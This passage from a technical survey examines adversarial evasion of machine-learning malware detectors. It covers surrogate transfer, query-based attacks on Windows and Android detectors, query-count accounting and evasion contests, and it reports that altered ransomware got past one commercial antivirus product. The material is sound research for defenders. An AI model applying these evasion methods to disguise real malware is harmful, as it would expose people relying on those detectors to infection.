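The evidence that the altered apps are realistic still has gaps. The team installed and started them on a simulated phone, which would reveal serious damage but could not check everything an app does. The team also argued that its method of making the apps made them plausible, and compared their statistics with those of benign apps, but did not ask analysts to inspect them.

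Another defence is a monotonic classifier, which never lowers its score when a feature increases. If every change available to the attacker can only increase features, no sequence of changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one, whether the attacker uses gradients or queries. Gimenez and colleagues prove this and propose 40 features chosen to be difficult for an attacker to reduce. The guarantee fails if the attacker finds a change that the designers left out. Pierazzi and colleagues also point to an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that raised many false alarms and caught 13% less malware on average.

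### Why decision trees are different

Detectors built from decision trees remained common, and even an attacker with full knowledge of one has no useful gradient to follow. Suppose a tree splits on whether a feature is greater than 40. When the feature is 30, increasing it slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. The score jumps once the feature passes 40, but the gradient at 30 doesn't indicate this.

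An attacker who wants to use gradients must therefore compute them on a surrogate. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, note that the surrogate must be a differentiable and reasonably smooth approximation of the target, and that one is not always available or easy to build. The attack must then transfer to the target, which depends on the two models making similar mistakes. Suciu and colleagues found almost no transfer even between two copies of MalConv trained on different data. At most 2 of 400 altered files that fooled one copy also fooled the other. They tested only attacks that computed the gradient once, and left stronger ones for later work.

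White-box attacks on tree models are still possible, however. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) presents two algorithms, one exact and one approximate, that use the structure of the trees to find evasive inputs. Both common types of tree ensemble were extremely easy to evade in a test on handwritten digits. A form of adversarial training made the trees hard to evade without reducing their accuracy, but this was shown only on the same task. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues report that attackers had also evaded the EMBER tree model for malware, though with more advanced attacks that needed more computation.

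### The case for testing with full access

Few real attackers have a detector's parameters, so white-box tests can seem unrealistic. Pierazzi and colleagues defend them with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows how it works. A vendor cannot be sure its model will stay secret, and some models are public, including one in Gmail's malware scanning that Nasr and colleagues later studied.

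White-box tests also suit a defender who owns the model, because the defender already has the parameters, can query the model freely and can test the exact version in use. Testing a substitute can make a model look much safer than it is. In experiments with MalConv, the same attack succeeded for 1% of files against a small version and 71% against a production-scale one.

The theorem about the two spaces implies that if no allowed change to the features can fool the classifier, no real program made with those changes can either, so the defender does not have to build programs to test. This requires the allowed feature changes to include everything an attacker could produce. If a feature-space attack does succeed, the defender still needs to find out whether a working program can achieve the same result.

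A white-box test measures the worst case only if the attack is strong enough to find it. Suciu and colleagues' version of the earlier gradient attack failed on every file, but their simpler attack succeeded on 71% of files against the same network. A defender who had tried only the first would have wrongly concluded that the network was secure. Athalye and colleagues' advice to include attacks that don't use gradients applies here too, especially when testing decision trees.

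Even a well-designed white-box test cannot show how likely an outsider is to succeed. An outsider may have to build a surrogate model or make many queries, and the test does not measure the effort either requires. It is better suited to comparing defences and finding weaknesses before release than to predicting how often a deployed detector will fail.

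## Why examples computed on one model fool another

A static gradient attack computed on a surrogate does not always transfer to the target. Biggio and colleagues' surrogates were nearly as useful as the target's own parameters, but Suciu and colleagues saw almost no transfer between two copies of one network. To find out why, Demontis and colleagues (USENIX Security Symposium, 2019) worked out how much an alteration computed on one model should raise another model's loss, and tested this prediction on handwritten digits and Android malware.

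### How far a borrowed gradient gets the attacker

The attacker wants to raise the target's loss, whose gradient at the original input is t. The gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same point is s. A change δ to the input raises the target's loss by about δ · t, the dot product of δ and t, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear, so it is accurate for small changes, and for larger ones if the loss curves little.

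The attacker cannot see t and so follows s instead. Dividing s by its length ‖s‖ gives a direction of length 1, and a step of size ε in that direction is δ = ε s/‖s‖. Putting this into the dot product gives:

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (s · t)/‖s‖ ≤ ε ‖t‖

The right-hand side is the rise that a white-box attacker would get by following t. A surrogate can match that rise only if its gradient points in exactly the same direction as t.

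If the attacker's step has length ε = 1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), the target's loss can rise by at most 5, the length of that gradient. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) gives the step (0.8, 0.6), which raises the target's loss by 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) gives the step (0.8, −0.6), which changes the loss by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With a surrogate gradient of (−3, −4), the target's loss would fall by 5, so the altered malware would look more malicious than the original. The length of the surrogate's gradient makes no difference, since (8, 6) gives the same 4.8 as (4, 3).

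Demontis and colleagues draw three factors from this analysis:

- **The size of the target's gradient.** It sets the upper limit. If the target's gradient were (0.3, 0.4), a perfectly aligned surrogate would raise the loss by only 0.5.
- **The alignment of the two gradients.** This is the share of the possible rise that the attacker gets, (s · t)/(‖s‖ ‖t‖), which equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 0.96 for the surrogate (4, 3) and 0 for (4, −3).
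- **The variability of the surrogate's loss.** Suppose the attacker trains the same kind of surrogate on several samples from one source. The variability is the variance of their losses at a given input. If it is high, the attack may exploit a quirk of one surrogate that the target doesn't share.

An outsider can estimate only the variability, because computing the other two factors requires the target's gradient. A defender who has the target can compute all three factors for any surrogate without running an attack. However, gradient size and variability can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm.

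The cosine formula also assumes a limit on the overall length of the change. Other limits lead to different steps, and the same two surrogates can then do better or worse:

| Limit on the change | Rise with surrogate (4, 3) | Rise with surrogate (4, −3) | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall length of 1 | 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Changes add up to 1, so the attacker alters only the most promising feature | 3 | 3 | 4 |
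| Each feature may change by 1 | 7 | −1 | 7 |

The surrogate (4, −3) is useless under the first limit but works as well as (4, 3) under the second. Attacks on malware classifiers often resemble the second case because they change only a few features.

### Ten surrogates against twelve Android detectors

Demontis and colleagues ran their malware experiments on the DREBIN collection of Android apps. They kept the 5,000 most informative of about a million yes-or-no features, which lowered detection by about 2% on average. Their attacker knew the features but not the target's training data, type or parameters, and could not query the target. The attack could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps but could not remove any. As in the study by Grosse and colleagues, the results concern lists of features rather than working apps.

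The team trained ten surrogate models: five kinds of classifier, each in a complex and a simple version. The simple versions had stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. The targets were ten models of the same kinds and two random forests, with thresholds set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign apps.

The table gives each surrogate's average success across all twelve targets and how often a white-box attack on each model succeeded with only five added features. The logistic and ridge classifiers are linear, like the linear SVM, but measure errors differently in training.

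| Kind of classifier | Transfer from the complex version, 30 features | Transfer from the simple version, 30 features | White-box attack on the complex version, 5 features | White-box attack on the simple version, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 43% | 62% | 98% | 27% |
| Logistic | 53% | 64% | 84% | 57% |
| Ridge | 25% | 44% | 99% | 34% |
| SVM with curved boundary | 51% | 62% | 49% | 17% |
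| Neural network | 58% | 62% | 57% | 35% |

In all five cases, the simple version was both the better surrogate and the harder target. The differences were statistically significant, though the one between the neural networks was small. All the percentages include the 5% to 13% of malware apps that the targets had missed before any attack.

The complex linear SVM had an alignment of only 0.22 with another complex linear SVM trained on different data, and 0.17 with a simple one. Yet attacks computed on it succeeded 96% of the time against the complex target and 25% of the time against the simple one. Since the alignments were similar, the gap is probably due to the complex target's larger gradients, which let even a poorly aligned attack work well.

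When two models were poorly aligned, features added to fool one could also help the other detect malware. The complex ridge classifier had an alignment of 0.04 with the simple curved SVM, which missed 8% of the malware before the attack and only 3% after it.

Across all pairs, alignment correlated with how close a transferred attack came to a white-box one, at 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for malware. One likely reason the malware correlation is weaker is that the malware attack changed only a few features, while the cosine formula describes a change spread over all of them.

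The random forests were the hardest malware classifiers to fool. Even with 30 added features, attacks from any surrogate fooled them at most 15% of the time. But on digits, attacks from almost any surrogate made the forests wrong about half the time, no better than guessing between two digits. The digit attack changed nearly every pixel slightly, and some trees had thresholds so close to a pixel's minimum or maximum value that a tiny change crossed them. In one tree, the threshold was 0.002 and the attack moved the feature from 0 to 0.028. Adding a few features to an app is unlikely to change the output of enough trees to fool a forest.

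The attacker didn't need much data. When Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogates on a fifth of the usual amount, the attacks' average success on malware changed by no more than five percentage points. This fits the results of Biggio and colleagues but not those of Suciu and colleagues, whose two networks read raw bytes and learned from very different collections. Demontis and colleagues did not test that case. Randomness in training can also make models differ. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks on the model in Gmail's malware scanning weakened, but still worked, after retraining with different randomness.

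### Simple surrogates and confident examples

A complex model can fit noise in its training data, which gives its loss many small, sharp peaks. A gradient attack moves the input to the nearest peak. If the same kind of model is trained on different files, that peak may move or disappear, and the altered input no longer fools the model. A simpler model has fewer and broader peaks, which another model is more likely to share. Without a sharp peak nearby, the attack also has to change the input more before the simple surrogate classifies it as benign.

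An attack is also more likely to fool the target if it goes well past the surrogate's threshold. Suppose a surrogate accepts an app after five added features, but the target accepts it only after eight. An attack that stops at five will fail against the target, while one that adds ten, chosen to lower the surrogate's score as far as possible, will succeed. Demontis and colleagues used such high-confidence attacks throughout. The extra margin allows for differences between the models, such as the gap Šrndić and Laskov found between PDFrate's scores and those of their local model. However, it requires more changes, which matters if each change risks breaking the program.

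Later work on images complicates the advice to use a simple surrogate. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that mild adversarial training of the surrogate improved transfer, but stronger training made it worse, even though it made the model's loss smoother still. They attribute this to training on heavily altered images, which turns the surrogate's gradients away from those of an ordinary target. Adversarial training can therefore increase smoothness while reducing alignment, and they say their results partly conflict with the rule that smoother surrogates are better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is more favourable to adversarially trained surrogates, finding that examples computed on them transfer across many families of image models.

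Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on four commercial image services. Surrogates of medium depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones. This only partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and parameters, while the DREBIN experiments compared models of the same kind with more or less regularisation. The commercial models also had unknown designs and much larger training sets, conditions closer to those a real outside attacker faces.

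There is less evidence from security data. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared surrogates for attacking language models that classify network traffic. Across eight test cases, a linear surrogate averaged a 50.5% success rate, against 50.1% for a more elaborate one built from decision trees. Using the simpler surrogate neither clearly helped nor hurt the attack.

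### One gradient step or ten

An attack that fits its surrogate too closely might transfer worse than a cruder one. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, using Windows malware from the EMBER collection. They computed attacks on a small neural network, the surrogate, and transferred them to a random forest of 200 trees. A one-step attack computed the surrogate's gradient once and moved every feature up or down by the same amount. A ten-step attack made smaller moves and recomputed the gradient after each one, within the same limit for each feature.

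The one-step attack succeeded more often than the ten-step attack at all eight limits tested. Its success rate peaked at 52.9%, while the ten-step attack peaked at 45.2% under a slightly looser limit. Averaged over all limits, the one-step attack succeeded 36.6% of the time and the ten-step attack 30.7%.

These figures give the share of all test files, benign and malicious, that the forest labelled wrongly, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense for malware. The forest already mislabelled about 11.8% of the files before the attack. The results for malware alone are more informative. The forest missed 10.7% of malware before the attack. At the limit where the one-step attack peaked, it missed 52.5% after the one-step attack and 43.6% after the ten-step attack, so the one-step attack still leads by about nine percentage points.

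Alevcan and colleagues attribute the one-step attack's lead on the forest to overfitting, because ten steps adapt the input to peculiarities of the neural network that the forest does not share. If so, the ten-step attack should do better than the one-step attack on the network itself. But dividing each attack's success rate on the forest by the reported ratio of forest success to network success gives about 66% on the network for both attacks at every limit. This also conflicts with their statement that success on the network rose as the limit loosened.

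A simpler explanation is that the ten-step attack changed the files less. Its changes were about 21% shorter on average, because steps in different directions can partly cancel. The first-order formula predicts a smaller rise in loss from a shorter change. The study did not compare changes of equal length, so it cannot separate this effect from overfitting.

Research on images offers support for both explanations. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reported that a basic multi-step attack transferred less well as the number of steps rose from one to ten, and attributed this to overfitting. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), found that ten steps fooled the surrogate 99.6% of the time and one step only 49.2%. But on the twelve other models and defences, the success rates average out to about 22%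 for ten steps and 29% for one. Overfitting should produce this pattern, which does not appear in the malware study.

But Zhang, Benz and colleagues (*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, 2022) found that the smaller changes made by multi-step attacks explain at least part of the difference. With enough steps, the multi-step attack transferred better than the one-step attack. Suya and colleagues call the customary ten steps arbitrary, and most of the attacks they tested improved with more. Several refined multi-step attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues also transferred far better than a one-step attack. The result for one and ten steps therefore doesn't show that weaker attacks generally transfer better.

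The malware study has other limits:

- **Features.** It reduced each program to 30 summary numbers, where the original EMBER detector uses more than 2,300. Attacks on so small a summary may not carry over to a fuller description.
- **Files.** The team altered the numbers and built no programs. Some of the features are counts or yes-or-no flags, which the attack could turn into fractions that no file can have. Alevcan and colleagues accordingly call their results an upper bound.
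- **Target.** The forest's reported accuracy and detection rate imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of benign files, far more than a production system could tolerate.
- **Repetition.** The experiment used one surrogate, one target and one random seed. The team's significance tests compare results at eight limits for that same pair of models, so they do not show that the difference would recur with another pair.

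Alevcan and colleagues also understate the access their attacker needed. They say the attack requires no access to the target, but they trained the surrogate on labels that the forest had assigned, which makes this a hybrid attack. They do not count the queries needed to get those labels. Labelling the whole training set would have taken 9,693 queries, more than ten times as many as Dang and colleagues' feedback-driven search needed for its hardest file, although an attacker could reuse the surrogate for any number of files. Even with the target's labels, the surrogate classified only 74% of the test files correctly, but that was enough for the attack to do considerable damage, as it was with Šrndić and Laskov's substitute SVM.

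### Making transfer harder

A defender can reduce transfer by shrinking the target's gradients or by making them point away from those of likely surrogates. Demontis and colleagues recommend shrinking them by using simpler, more strongly regularised models. For the linear SVM, regularisation cut the success of a white-box attack with five added features from 98% to 27% without reducing detection of unaltered malware. With 30 added features, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time, so the attacker had to change more but could still usually evade detection. Regularising the neural network, however, raised the share of unaltered malware it missed from 5% to 11%.

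Changing the direction of the gradients is harder to rely on, because the attacker chooses the surrogate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) uses gradient similarity to study how training settings affect an image classifier's resistance to both transfer and query attacks. Alevcan and colleagues recommend adversarial training with one-step examples, and combining different kinds of detector so that an input computed on one model is less likely to fool them all. They tested neither, and Šrndić and Laskov's experience with PDFrate suggests that training against one attack may leave a detector open to another. Poor gradient alignment is also less of an obstacle to an attacker who can adapt to the target's outputs. McFadden and colleagues found that such adaptive attacks transferred better than stored examples.

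## Counting the queries, 2017 to 2023

Dang and colleagues' label-only search needed up to 786 queries to get a single PDF past PDFrate. By 2023, researchers reported evading Android detectors with 40 or fewer queries per file. Feedback-driven attacks did come to need fewer queries over these years, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the targets were different, the Android attack used scores instead of labels, and researchers disagreed about which queries to count.

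### Learning from verdicts alone

Anderson and colleagues first presented their attack in 2017 and published a fuller account in 2018. They used reinforcement learning to train a program, called an agent, to modify malicious Windows programs. The agent tried different changes and gradually learned from rewards which change to make next. It earned a reward only when the target labelled the modified program benign, so the attack worked with label-only access.

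The target, a forerunner of the EMBER tree model, was trained on 100,000 files. At the chosen threshold, it caught about 90% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of benign files. The team trained four agents on different collections of malware and allowed each 50,000 changes, with a verdict after every change. They then tested each agent on 200 new files, with at most ten changes per file.

The agents succeeded on 10% to 24% of the files that the target had originally caught. Choosing the changes at random succeeded on 9% to 23%. The largest gap between an agent and random choice was three percentage points, or about six files, so the agents had learned very little from 50,000 verdicts.

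Even these results may overstate the attack's success. For convenience, the team had the agents describe each file with the kinds of features the target used, and expected this to help the attack. A real attacker might not know those features. The team also ran ten of the evasive files, and only eight worked properly.

They also tested adversarial training. After they retrained the target on 1,543 evasive versions of ransomware, the same agent's success rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. They warned that some of this improvement might be spurious, because their editing software left distinctive traces in the files and the retrained model could have learned to recognise those traces instead of malware.

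### Why a score guides a search better than a label

Suppose a detector flags every file that scores 0.8 or more, and a malicious file scores 0.98. One change lowers the score to 0.91, and another leaves it at 0.98. An attacker who sees scores knows after two queries which change helped. An attacker who sees only labels gets "malicious" both times and cannot tell which change helped, because the label stays the same until the score drops below 0.8.

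The gap in queries between attackers who see scores and those who see only labels grows when evasion takes several changes at once. Suppose an attacker can make 20 changes, only three lower the score, and the verdict flips only when all three are present. An attacker who sees scores can identify the three with 20 queries, one for each change. If the attacker sees only labels, those 20 queries all return "malicious", as does every pair of changes, and only one of the 1,140 possible sets of three returns "benign".

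Scores don't always show an attacker which changes help. A change that works only in combination with another may look useless alone, and a decision-tree model's score may not move until a feature crosses a threshold. Labels can also be more useful than the example suggests. If the attacker is willing to alter the file heavily, many more versions may evade the detector, so the attacker can find one with little guidance.

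*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) measured how much seeing a detector's score helps an attacker. The targets were dynamic detectors that examine a program's API calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. The attacker knew that the target used API calls but did not know its model or parameters. The team trained the detectors on 360,000 files and tested the attack on 18,000 malicious ones. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1% of benign files.

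The table shows how well the attack worked against one target, a neural network that takes sequences as input. The team compared random changes with changes modelled on the behaviour of benign programs.

| Changes | Queries allowed | Success with scores | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 69.3% | 39.5% |
| Random | 200 | 79.7% | 42.3% |
| Modelled on benign programs | 100 | 84.8% | 82.2% |
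| Modelled on benign programs | 200 | 97.5% | 88.0% |

Seeing the classifier's score raised success by 30 to 37 percentage points when the changes were random, but by only about 3 points at 100 queries and 10 at 200 when they were modelled on benign programs. An attacker who already has a good idea of what benign software looks like needs less feedback from the target.

These figures come from the preprint. The published version, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, December 2020), again reported about 98% success with scores, but only 64% with labels. Scores therefore raised the best success rate by 10 points in the preprint and 34 points in the published version.

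The preprint also tests a possible defence, a detector that examines both API calls and readable text in the file. When the attacker altered only the API calls, the label-only attack succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 90% against a detector that used API calls alone. When the attacker altered both the API calls and the text, the success rate returned to 90%.

### Spending queries on smaller changes

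Rosenberg and colleagues mainly tried to save queries. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, also tried to limit how much the attack added to each file, because an unusually large file could attract attention. They attacked the EMBER tree model and MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, with budgets of 10 to 510 queries per file. They designed their changes not to affect what a program does, so they did not run each version in a sandbox.

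The 2020 preprint *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* gives results for 500 malicious files. The table shows one of the two kinds of change the team tested. When the classifier returned scores, the team could choose how strongly the search favoured small additions, which is why the table has three rows for the same budget.

| Answer and priority | Queries allowed | Tree model: files still detected | Tree model: average addition | MalConv: files still detected | MalConv: average addition |
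|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, small additions favoured | 500 | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |
| Score, intermediate | 500 | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| Score, size almost ignored | 500 | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| Label only | 30 | 31% | 1,080 KB | 4% | 880 KB |
| Label only | 500 | 21% | 830 KB | 4% | 490 KB |

Against the tree model, access to the score mainly reduced the amount of content added. With 500 queries, the intermediate score-guided search and the label-only search left nearly the same share of files detected, but the score-guided search added 23% less content. Against MalConv, the label-only search left fewer files detected than the intermediate score-guided search and added about the same amount of content.

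Extra queries also mainly reduced the amount of data the attack added to each file. When the label-only budget rose from 30 to 500 queries, MalConv's detection rate stayed at 4%, but the average addition shrank by nearly half. The tree model's detection rate fell by ten percentage points, and the average addition shrank by about a quarter. Files still grew conspicuously. The original malware averaged 343 KB, and against the tree model even the intermediate setting nearly tripled the size of a typical file.

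Subtracting the table's detection rates from 100% would exaggerate the attack's success, because both models missed some malware even without an attack. On the larger collection from which the 500 files came, MalConv caught only 69% of unmodified malware and the tree model 95%. Both models also wrongly flagged nearly 4% of benign files, so evasion would probably be easier at the stricter thresholds used in production.

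The team then uploaded 200 files prepared against the tree model to VirusTotal. On average, the number of antivirus products that detected a file fell from about 47 to 35, out of 70. Random additions reduced it to 41, so nearly half of the drop did not depend on feedback from the tree model. Demetrio and colleagues tested no defences but noted that their changes could not fool a dynamic detector, because the program would behave exactly as before.

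### Sixty attempts per file

Query counts from studies that used different files and detectors are a poor guide to which attack needs fewer queries. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared three attacks on the same 5,000 malicious Windows programs and the same copies of the EMBER tree model and MalConv, allowing 60 attempts per file.

Their own attack, which used only labels, succeeded for 74.4% of files against the tree model and 97.7% against MalConv. The label-only attack by Demetrio and colleagues succeeded for 50.0% and 63.6%, respectively. Giving that attack access to scores made little difference and sometimes lowered its success slightly. The attack by Anderson and colleagues had the lowest success rate and did no better with a trained agent than with random choice.

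The comparison was fairer than most but still favoured some attacks over others. The three attacks could make different kinds of changes, and the cap of 60 queries was low for a method its designers had tested with up to 510. Song and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which several search methods used the same set of changes. Their method still did much better than random choice.

They also checked whether altered programs still worked. In a small sample, more than 60% failed to run or behaved differently after a single change made with the software of Anderson and colleagues. With their own software, the figure was under 4%. A count of evasive files means little if many of them no longer work, and testing a broken file against the classifier wastes a query.

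The team next attacked the static scanners of three commercial antivirus products, which they ran on their own machines. The attack succeeded on 32% to 48% of 1,000 files, depending on the product. Random choice did about as well against one product and eight or nine percentage points worse against the other two.

More than 80% of the files that evaded one of the two open models also evaded the other, but fewer than 7% carried over between those models and the commercial products. Demetrio and colleagues counted how many of 70 products on VirusTotal detected each file. Their results look more favourable to transfer, but a file can lose a dozen detections while a given product still catches it.

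Evading a static scanner does not guarantee an infection. Song and colleagues ran 30 altered ransomware files on machines protected by three full antivirus products. Two blocked the files, but the third let all 30 encrypt data, although its online version detected all the ransomware. The team recommended that vendors rely more on dynamic detection.

### Android detectors with unknown features

He, Xia and colleagues (2023) presented the AdvDroidZero attack in *Efficient Query-Based Attack against ML-Based Android Malware Detection under Zero Knowledge Setting*. The attacker knew that the target used static analysis, but not its features, model or training data. The attacker did need scores from the target, so "zero knowledge" describes only what the attacker knew beforehand.

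Scores are especially useful to an attacker who does not know which features the target classifier uses. If changing part of an app leaves the score exactly the same, the classifier may not use that part, and the attacker can concentrate on others. A label would usually stay the same whether the change affected the score slightly or not at all.

The team attacked five Android detectors, including the original DREBIN classifier, using 100 malicious apps that the detector had caught. Reported success ranged from 50% to 92% with 10 queries per app, and from 90% to 100% with 40. Random choice from the same set of changes reached 87% to 100% with 40 queries, so the available changes accounted for much of the success. Feedback mattered more with fewer queries. Against DREBIN with 10 queries, the guided attack succeeded for 57% of apps and random choice for 39%.

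He and colleagues also tested a detector designed to resist altered apps, which rejects inputs that its model of normal data reconstructs poorly. The attack succeeded for 26% of apps with 10 queries, 50% with 20 and 77% with 30. The defence slowed evasion but did not stop an attacker who could make slightly more queries.

### Queries missing from the published counts

The table below compares the five studies. Its last column lists details that the number of queries allowed per file doesn't show.

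| Study | Answer | Target | Queries allowed per file | Reported result | Outside the per-file count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Label | Tree model for Windows files | 10 | 10% to 24% success | 50,000 training steps for each agent |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Score or label | Neural network reading API calls | 200 | 98% success with scores; 88% or 64% with labels | No training on the target's answers |
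| Demetrio and colleagues | Score or label | EMBER tree model and MalConv | 510 | 4% to 57% of files still detected at 500 queries | No training on the target's answers |
| Song and colleagues | Label | EMBER tree model and MalConv | 60 | 74% and 98% success | Lessons from earlier files |
| He and colleagues | Score | Five Android detectors | 40 | 90% to 100% success | Apps on which the editing software crashed |

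When an attacker trains a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) in advance, the average number of queries per file can depend heavily on how many files the attacker disguises with it. Suppose the attacker uses 5,000 queries for training and then 10 on each file. The average is 5,000/100 + 10 = 60 queries per file over 100 files, and 5,000/10,000 + 10 = 10.5 over 10,000 files. An attacker with only one file to disguise would need 5,010 queries.

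Anderson and colleagues allowed 10 queries for each of 200 test files, but spreading the 50,000 training steps over those files adds another 250 per file. The best agent succeeded on at most 48 files, so each success took more than 1,000 training queries. That agent also found 2,085 evasive versions during training, about one for every 24 steps. Whether the number of queries per success is high or low depends on whether those versions count as useful output.

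Demetrio and colleagues later put the average number of training queries at roughly 1,600, far below the 50,000 steps that Anderson and colleagues describe. The four agents found an average of 1,673 evasive versions in training, so the lower figure may be a count of evasive versions mistaken for a count of queries.

The same issue affects attacks that use the target's outputs to train a surrogate. Rosenberg and colleagues compared their label-only attack, which averaged 143 queries per file, with an earlier surrogate attack that needed about 2,258. They attributed the difference to the queries used to build the surrogate. If almost all 2,258 went into building it, an attacker who reused the surrogate would use fewer queries in total than with the label-only attack from the sixteenth file onwards. The surrogate attack also succeeded more often, on over 99.9% of files.

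Rosenberg and colleagues rejected this objection. They argued that an attacker usually wants to disguise a single piece of malware, and that a cloud service may block anyone who sends too many queries in a short time, regardless of how many files the attacker later disguises. The first argument depends on how many files the attacker wants to disguise, but the second applies to anyone who has to build a surrogate from a closely watched service.

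A per-file query count is harder to interpret when an attack learns across files. The attack by Song and colleagues reuses changes that worked on earlier files, so queries on the first files help with the later ones. An attacker with only one file would not get this help. After finding an evasive version, the published procedure also sends more queries to identify unnecessary changes, and it does not count these queries towards the cap.

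An average over successful attacks alone leaves out the queries spent on failures. Against DREBIN, He and colleagues reported such averages of 9.0 queries for their attack, 10.6 for an Android adaptation of Song and colleagues' attack, and 9.9 for random choice. Including failures reverses the order of the last two. Random choice succeeded for 54 apps, and its reported success rate of 90% implies that another six failed after using all 40 queries, which raises its average to about 14.3 queries per success. The adapted attack had only one such failure, which raises its average to about 11.4.

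Neither calculation includes apps on which the editing software crashed, which Pierazzi and colleagues had also left out. The 100% that He and colleagues report for their own attack on DREBIN therefore means 74 evasive apps from a sample of 100, and the 90% for random choice means 54. The exclusions made the gap between the two methods look smaller, at 10 percentage points instead of 20.

A cap on queries also lowers the average number of queries per success, because it excludes files that need more queries than the cap allows. Suppose one file needs 5 queries and another needs 500. With a cap of 40, the attack succeeds only on the first file and averages 5 queries per success. Without the cap, it succeeds on both and averages 252.5, about 50 times as many.

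Studies can also define success differently. In a test on VirusTotal, He and colleagues allowed 10 queries and used the share of antivirus products that detected an app as the score. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced the number of products that detected the app. By this measure, they succeeded for 71 (92%) of the 77 apps that VirusTotal analysed in time. On average, about seven products still detected each of the 71 apps, down from 13.

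A fairer comparison would state how many files shared the preparation and divide all queries, including those used for preparation and failed attempts, by the number of working files that evade the target. Few of these studies report enough to calculate this ratio. Even within their preprint, Rosenberg and colleagues report 143 queries in one test and an average of 17.7 in another test of much the same label-only attack, with a similar success rate.

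### Thousands of queries for general-purpose attacks

The attacks with budgets of tens or hundreds of queries were designed for malware. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, tested two general-purpose query attacks on a neural network trained on EMBER features. Their defence examines inputs more closely when the network is uncertain and makes the feature values less precise.

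The Square attack averaged 2,847 queries, with a cap of 5,000, and succeeded for 24.3% of inputs. HopSkipJump averaged 1,923 queries, with a cap of 3,000, and succeeded for 18.7%. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that so many queries make an attack expensive and easier for query monitoring to catch.

The true number of queries per successful attack may be several times higher. If the 75.7% of Square attacks that failed had each used 5,000 queries, the average over all Square attacks would be at least 3,785. The reported average is lower, so it probably covers only successful attacks, unless failed attacks stopped early. If every failed attack used its full query limit, Square needed about 18,400 queries per success and HopSkipJump about 15,000.

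These numbers do not show that a malware-specific attack would need thousands of queries to beat the defence. The two general-purpose attacks altered lists of features, not working files, and used no particular knowledge of what benign software looks like. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi did not test any of the five attacks above against their defence, but they did test an attack that used the network's gradients and took the defence into account. It succeeded for 31.5% of inputs after an average of 38 queries, all of which the attacker could run on a private copy of the model.

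## Contests, deployed detectors and what real attackers do

In most of the studies so far, one team chose the target, built the attack and decided how many queries to allow. In public contests, entrants attack detectors that other people built, under rules that apply to everyone. Three contests from 2019 to 2021 gave attackers very different access.

| Contest | What attackers knew | What the targets returned | Queries by the winner | What won |
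|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Windows malware | Training data, features and general kind of model | Nothing | None allowed | Discrete search with the gradient as a guide |
| 2020, Windows malware | Almost nothing | A label or a score (accounts differ) | 741 | Expert knowledge, tried out on local models |
| 2021, phishing pages | Almost nothing | A score | 320 | Expert knowledge of web pages |

### Attacking unseen defences, 2019

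*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 contest from both the organisers' and the winners' perspectives. Nine teams submitted four sets of altered malware and five defences, and the organisers tested every attack on every defence. Each program was represented by a list of 22,761 yes-or-no features that recorded which system functions it called. Attackers received 3,800 malicious lists and could switch features on but not off. Nobody had to build a working program, so the results apply only to feature space.

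The attackers could neither inspect nor query the rival defences, so they had to compute their attacks on surrogate models. Gradients are less reliable for yes-or-no features, a problem Grosse, Papernot and colleagues had met on Android. The winning method, GRAMS, dealt with this by using the surrogate's gradient to suggest which features to switch and keeping a change only if it increased the surrogate's loss.

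Before the contest, the winners compared GRAMS with a purely gradient-based attack that rounds its result to yes-or-no values at the end. Against a network hardened with examples from a third attack, the strongest version of GRAMS succeeded on 91% of the malware and the purely gradient-based attack on 20%. Against a network hardened with GRAMS's own examples, the figures were 16% and 8.5%. GRAMS is also a static gradient attack, so the comparison supports using the gradient better rather than doing without it.

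All four attacks fooled an undefended network at least 85% of the time. Two of the attacks never succeeded against the five submitted defences, and GRAMS succeeded with 2% to 44% of the malware, depending on the defence. The defences missed 5% to 11% of the unaltered malware, so three of the five caught GRAMS's files more reliably than the originals. The contest ranked each attack by its worst result, so, as Verwer and colleagues point out, an entrant who submitted the malware unchanged would have won.

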